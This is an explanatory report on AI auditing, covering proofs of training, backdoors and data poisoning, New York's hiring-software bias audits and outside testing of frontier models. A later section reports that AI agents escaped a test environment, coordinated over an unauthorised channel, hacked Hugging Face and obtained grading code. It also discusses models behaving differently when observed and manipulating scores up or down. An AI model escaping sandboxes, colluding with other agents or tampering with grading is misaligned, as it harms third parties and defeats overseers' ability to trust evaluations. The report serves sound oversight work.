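The auditor can save money by repeating only parts of the run. AFTUNE, a system by Jin and colleagues, allows such spot checks on both fine-tuning and the model's answers. It divides fine-tuning into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps. Spot checks work well against widespread tampering, but if the provider tampered with one block in 1,000 and the client checked ten, the chance of detection would be 1 per cent. The check also would not reveal poisoned examples in the data or a backdoor in the base model, because the client supplies the data and the provider publishes only a hash of the base model.

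### Proofs of training and zkLLMPoT

A zero-knowledge proof of training would show that a model came from the committed data by the declared method, without revealing the data or the weights. So far it is practical only for tiny models. *zkLLMPoT*, by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), gives proving times for earlier systems. One of them, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image network with 10.1 million weights, so proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger. Another system, which also proves a privacy guarantee, took 100 hours for a model with 41,000 weights.

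Despite its name, which stands for zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, zkLLMPoT does not prove how training went. It proves how well the finished model does on a test:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, usually how well the model predicts the next token, and the range of acceptable results.
2. The trainer publishes a commitment to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test text, so the trainer cannot adjust the model to suit it.
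4. The trainer runs the committed model on the text and proves that the reported result is correct.

The time needed for a proof no longer depends on the number of training steps. For 512 tokens of text, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it takes less than half a second. The trainer must also commit to the weights once per model, which takes about two minutes per billion weights, or nearly half an hour for the largest model. Liang and colleagues obtained these figures by timing the separate operations on artificial numbers and adding up the results, so they have not shown that a complete proof for a real model would be as fast. A test on 1,000 texts of this length would take about 36 hours for the largest model if the trainer proved them one at a time on the same hardware.

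The proof could stop a supplier from inventing good results or training its model on the test questions. It offers little protection against backdoors, because a backdoor leaves test results unchanged unless the auditor happens to include the trigger. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a wider guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

### Harmful data, correctly recorded

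If someone plants 250 documents on the web in March and the developer collects and hashes its training data in April, every later check will confirm that the developer used the right files, because hashes only identify the documents and don't show what a model learns from them. Genuine records can cause the same problem. The bank's model may have learned its penalty for poor districts from past loan decisions, and a flawless proof of training would then show that the penalty came from genuine files.

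Someone still has to examine the data, and 250 documents are easy to miss among hundreds of millions. The records are much more useful once an investigator knows what to look for. If the bank discovers a trigger after an attack and the developer has kept the hashed files, a text search can find the documents that contain it. The sourcing records may then show who supplied those documents, and the investigator can use the hashes to identify every other model trained on the same files.

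## How have audits worked in practice?

Outside tests have led companies to fix problems in frontier models before releasing them. New York City's law on hiring software, the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI, has worked less well. Few employers have published audits, and a state review called the city's enforcement ineffective. In both fields, the audited organisations have had considerable influence over whether an audit happened and what the auditor could see.

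### What New York's bias audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or screens candidates for jobs and promotions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software.

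The main figure in a Local Law 144 audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software.

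If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss a large difference between groups among the top candidates. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, then 4% of the women and 16% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.25.

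Missing data cause further uncertainty. In 83 per cent of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues analysed, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and auditors leave these people out of the calculation. Suppose the software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9, but another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45/140 and their ratio 0.64. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

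Some audits contain little information about the employer that published them. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same software, and readers often cannot tell how much came from the employer in question. If there are too few real applicants, the auditor may use test data, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator, which contain no information about how the software treats anyone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules also leave the auditor largely free to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

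### Employers decide whether the law covers them

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, 14 (about 5 per cent) had published an audit.

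Nobody can say how many of the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if the software "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weights the software's score and an interview at 40 per cent each and a written test at 20 per cent is therefore not covered, even if a competitor using the same software is. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and employers do not have to report them to the city.

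Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where a missing audit may mean that the employer has broken the law, has decided that the law doesn't cover it, or does not use such software. Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York.

The law also gives employers with bad results a reason not to publish them. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year. A published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that withholds its results from one that the law does not cover. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish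 them.

This may explain why the early published results looked so good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although auditors in the companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are not directly comparable, since each audit contains many ratios, and neither sample shows what the unpublished audits found.

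### The audit of the enforcers

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The DCWP relied on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's hotline. Operators sent 75 per cent of the test calls to the wrong place. The department received only two complaints about hiring software in those two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026).

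The Comptroller also repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published audits. City staff had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations. City staff had not followed their own written procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the software. By November 2026 it had a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and algorithmic decision-making was one of its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). A bill before the City Council would add an office for complaints about AI. These changes should help the city find bad audits, but they do not change the definition that lets employers decide whether they need one. The city could require every employer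 that uses hiring software to declare which product it uses and why the law does or does not apply, so that investigators have a statement to check.

In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) looked more widely at audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics, campaigners and consultants. They found that only some of these audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted, and they linked success to an audit's design, methods and the institutions around it. New York's experience fits that conclusion. The Comptroller did not need the department's permission to examine its work, and the department had to respond in public. A bias audit, however, goes to an employer that chose and paid the auditor, and the law does not require the employer to change anything.

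### Outside tests of frontier models

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, describes how outside testing of frontier models worked at the end of 2025. The few testers with access to unreleased models worked under confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely saw. Tests usually covered one version of a model at one point in time, and companies often updated their systems without inviting the testers back. Few assessors looked at how a company made decisions about safety.

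In tests of unreleased models, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems that the developers then addressed. Such changes to a product are better evidence of an audit's value than a favourable report. But the public mostly learns about them from the companies, and a list of repaired faults does not show how many the testers missed.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, has published some of the more detailed assessments. For METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI gave it access to the model before release, let it read the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, copying itself beyond human control or sabotaging its developer. It also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had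 to approve the text, so readers could not tell whether OpenAI would have let METR publish the opposite conclusion.

In another 2025 assessment, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of sabotaging people's work with catastrophic results. METR agreed with that estimate but disputed parts of the argument. The review was closer to financial auditing than a capability test is, because METR checked the company's own claims against evidence, some of it unpublished.

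### Grading how much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and METR's review of the sabotage report is one of its first examples. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more unpublished information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would require methods that do not yet exist. The auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4.

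Financial auditors distinguish error from fraud, and the same distinction applies to AI audits. An AAL-1 auditor might notice that a developer had miscalculated how often its model refuses dangerous requests, but would probably not notice that the developer had deliberately removed the worst transcripts before handing over the rest. Meta manipulated evidence in a similar way when it deleted scam ads that Japanese regulators were likely to find. A company that advertises an AAL-1 audit as proof of its honesty would therefore be claiming too much.

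Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine companies instead of single models, because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the company. The company may run a riskier version internally, or change a filter or a system prompt after the audit. It may also protect its public service well but not the computers that store the weights. Audit reports should therefore state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings should lapse when those conditions change. For a service that sends some requests to an older model, as Anthropic's did in its September tests, one condition would be which model answers which requests.

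The levels describe how strong the evidence is and do not rank companies by safety. An AAL-2 audit, for example, could establish with some confidence that a developer's safeguards were poor.

### Should auditors work inside the company?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies so that others could verify a slowdown. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Krywko collected several objections in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

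Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, calls the proposal "extremely naive". He says that auditors can get no more done with a million documents than with none, and that they mainly need access to people. But he fears that evaluators who have a desk in the office and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise staff they have befriended. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, likewise expects "cultural capture".

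These worries are a reason to limit each evaluator's stay and to stop evaluators from moving straight into jobs at the company, but not to rule out embedding. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods both for auditors joining a company and for company staff becoming auditors. The six-week and four-month assessments at OpenAI make close friendships less likely, but they also leave evaluators less time to learn how the company works.

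The dispute over publication concerns what Anthropic could redact. Amodei wrote that the company would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any such right in a first proposal gives up too much. Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial, not technical. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

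Anthropic has good reasons to redact some things, since a report that explained how to get past its monitoring would help attackers. But the permitted categories are broad enough to cover many unfavourable findings. Suppose evaluators discover that the monitoring misses 30 per cent of dangerous actions by the company's own agents. Anthropic could remove that number under the stated rule because it is security-sensitive, and readers could not tell whether the motive was security or embarrassment. Someone outside the company should therefore rule on disputed redactions. The evaluators could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the full report, so that a regulator or court that later obtained it could check that nobody had altered it.

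Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, raises the problem that models can answer differently depending on who seems to be asking, as Transluce's study of user identities found. Better access to staff would not solve this. Chiodo would address it by sampling a model's behaviour when the model does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use do not reveal new problems before they occur. An auditor could reasonably use both ordinary conversations, to find out how the model behaves now, and designed tests, to look for dangers that have not yet appeared.

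There may also be too few qualified auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody else can check that role's work. The companies recruit from the same small group. One member of the writing group for *Trust but Verify*, the November study of California's law, has since joined Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI. An evaluator who hopes for a job at one of these companies has a reason to judge it leniently, though such moves do not discredit earlier work.

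Verifying a slowdown would also take different skills from testing a model. An evaluator would have to account for the company's computing hardware, since a hidden training run needs a lot of it. If a company had 100,000 AI chips and its records covered the use of only 80,000, the evaluator would need to find out how the other 20,000 were being used. Even a complete account would show only how much computing the company had used, and better training methods can improve a model without more computing.

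### When the test itself fails

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, not stealing the answers.

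The grading was vulnerable too. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in November, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code.

An auditor cannot rely on a score if the system being tested could have manipulated it. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and its developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves 50. If the model gets access to the grading code, it might find a way to score 70 without being any more capable, or to score 20 and seem safer than it is. The false low score is worse for a safety audit because nobody is likely to investigate a reassuring result.

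The audit should cover the test environment. The grading program should run on a separate computer that the agents cannot reach, and the log of their actions should be stored where they cannot change it. A second person could independently grade a sample of the saved work and compare the scores. Before the test begins, security specialists should try to escape from the environment themselves. Auditors who build their own test environments need the same checks, because an agent could escape from those too.

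On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. If the California case goes to trial, the court may have to decide which precautions a developer should have taken, and its ruling would give auditors at least one legal benchmark for test environments.

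### What financial auditing offers, and where the comparison fails

Supporters of AI audits often point to financial auditing, in which outsiders examine a company's confidential records and publish an opinion that investors can use. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, draws on that tradition to criticise the White House accord, which calls for independent assessment without defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped design a developer's safety controls could therefore also assess them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave this gap.

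| | Audits of listed companies in the United States | Audits of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The audited company pays | The developer usually grants the access and sometimes provides funding |
| Liability | Investors can sue and regulators can punish a negligent auditor | Largely unsettled |
| Standards | Detailed rules for both the accounts and the audit | No common standard for a rigorous audit |
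| Licensing | Accountants need a licence, and a public oversight board inspects audit firms | A register planned in California, and a general competence requirement in Illinois |

*Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when financial auditors depend on a few big clients for their income. Both companies collapsed after their auditors had failed to stop large frauds. AI auditors could be even more dependent because there are so few frontier developers. If an audit firm earned all its income in equal shares from the six companies that signed the accord, it would lose a sixth of that income if it upset one of them enough to leave.

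Anthropic has proposed a policy framework that would require large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A system of rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. The assignment matters more than the ban on financial ties, because a developer creates such a tie when it hires and pays an evaluator.

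Experimental evidence supports assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second team. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the random assignment contributed.

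An AI regulator could copy that arrangement, but not the legal limit on emissions, because no comparable limit defines a safe AI model. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra warns that people are talking about verification and auditing before the science is ready. No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims about this that an auditor could confirm or refute. Good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds that there is little agreement even on which risks matter most and how they might arise.

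No third party can confirm a developer's claim that its model is safe in the way a bank can confirm a company's cash balance to a financial auditor. An AI auditor can check whether the developer ran the described tests on the released model and reported the results correctly, but deciding whether those results make the model safe enough to release still requires judgement.
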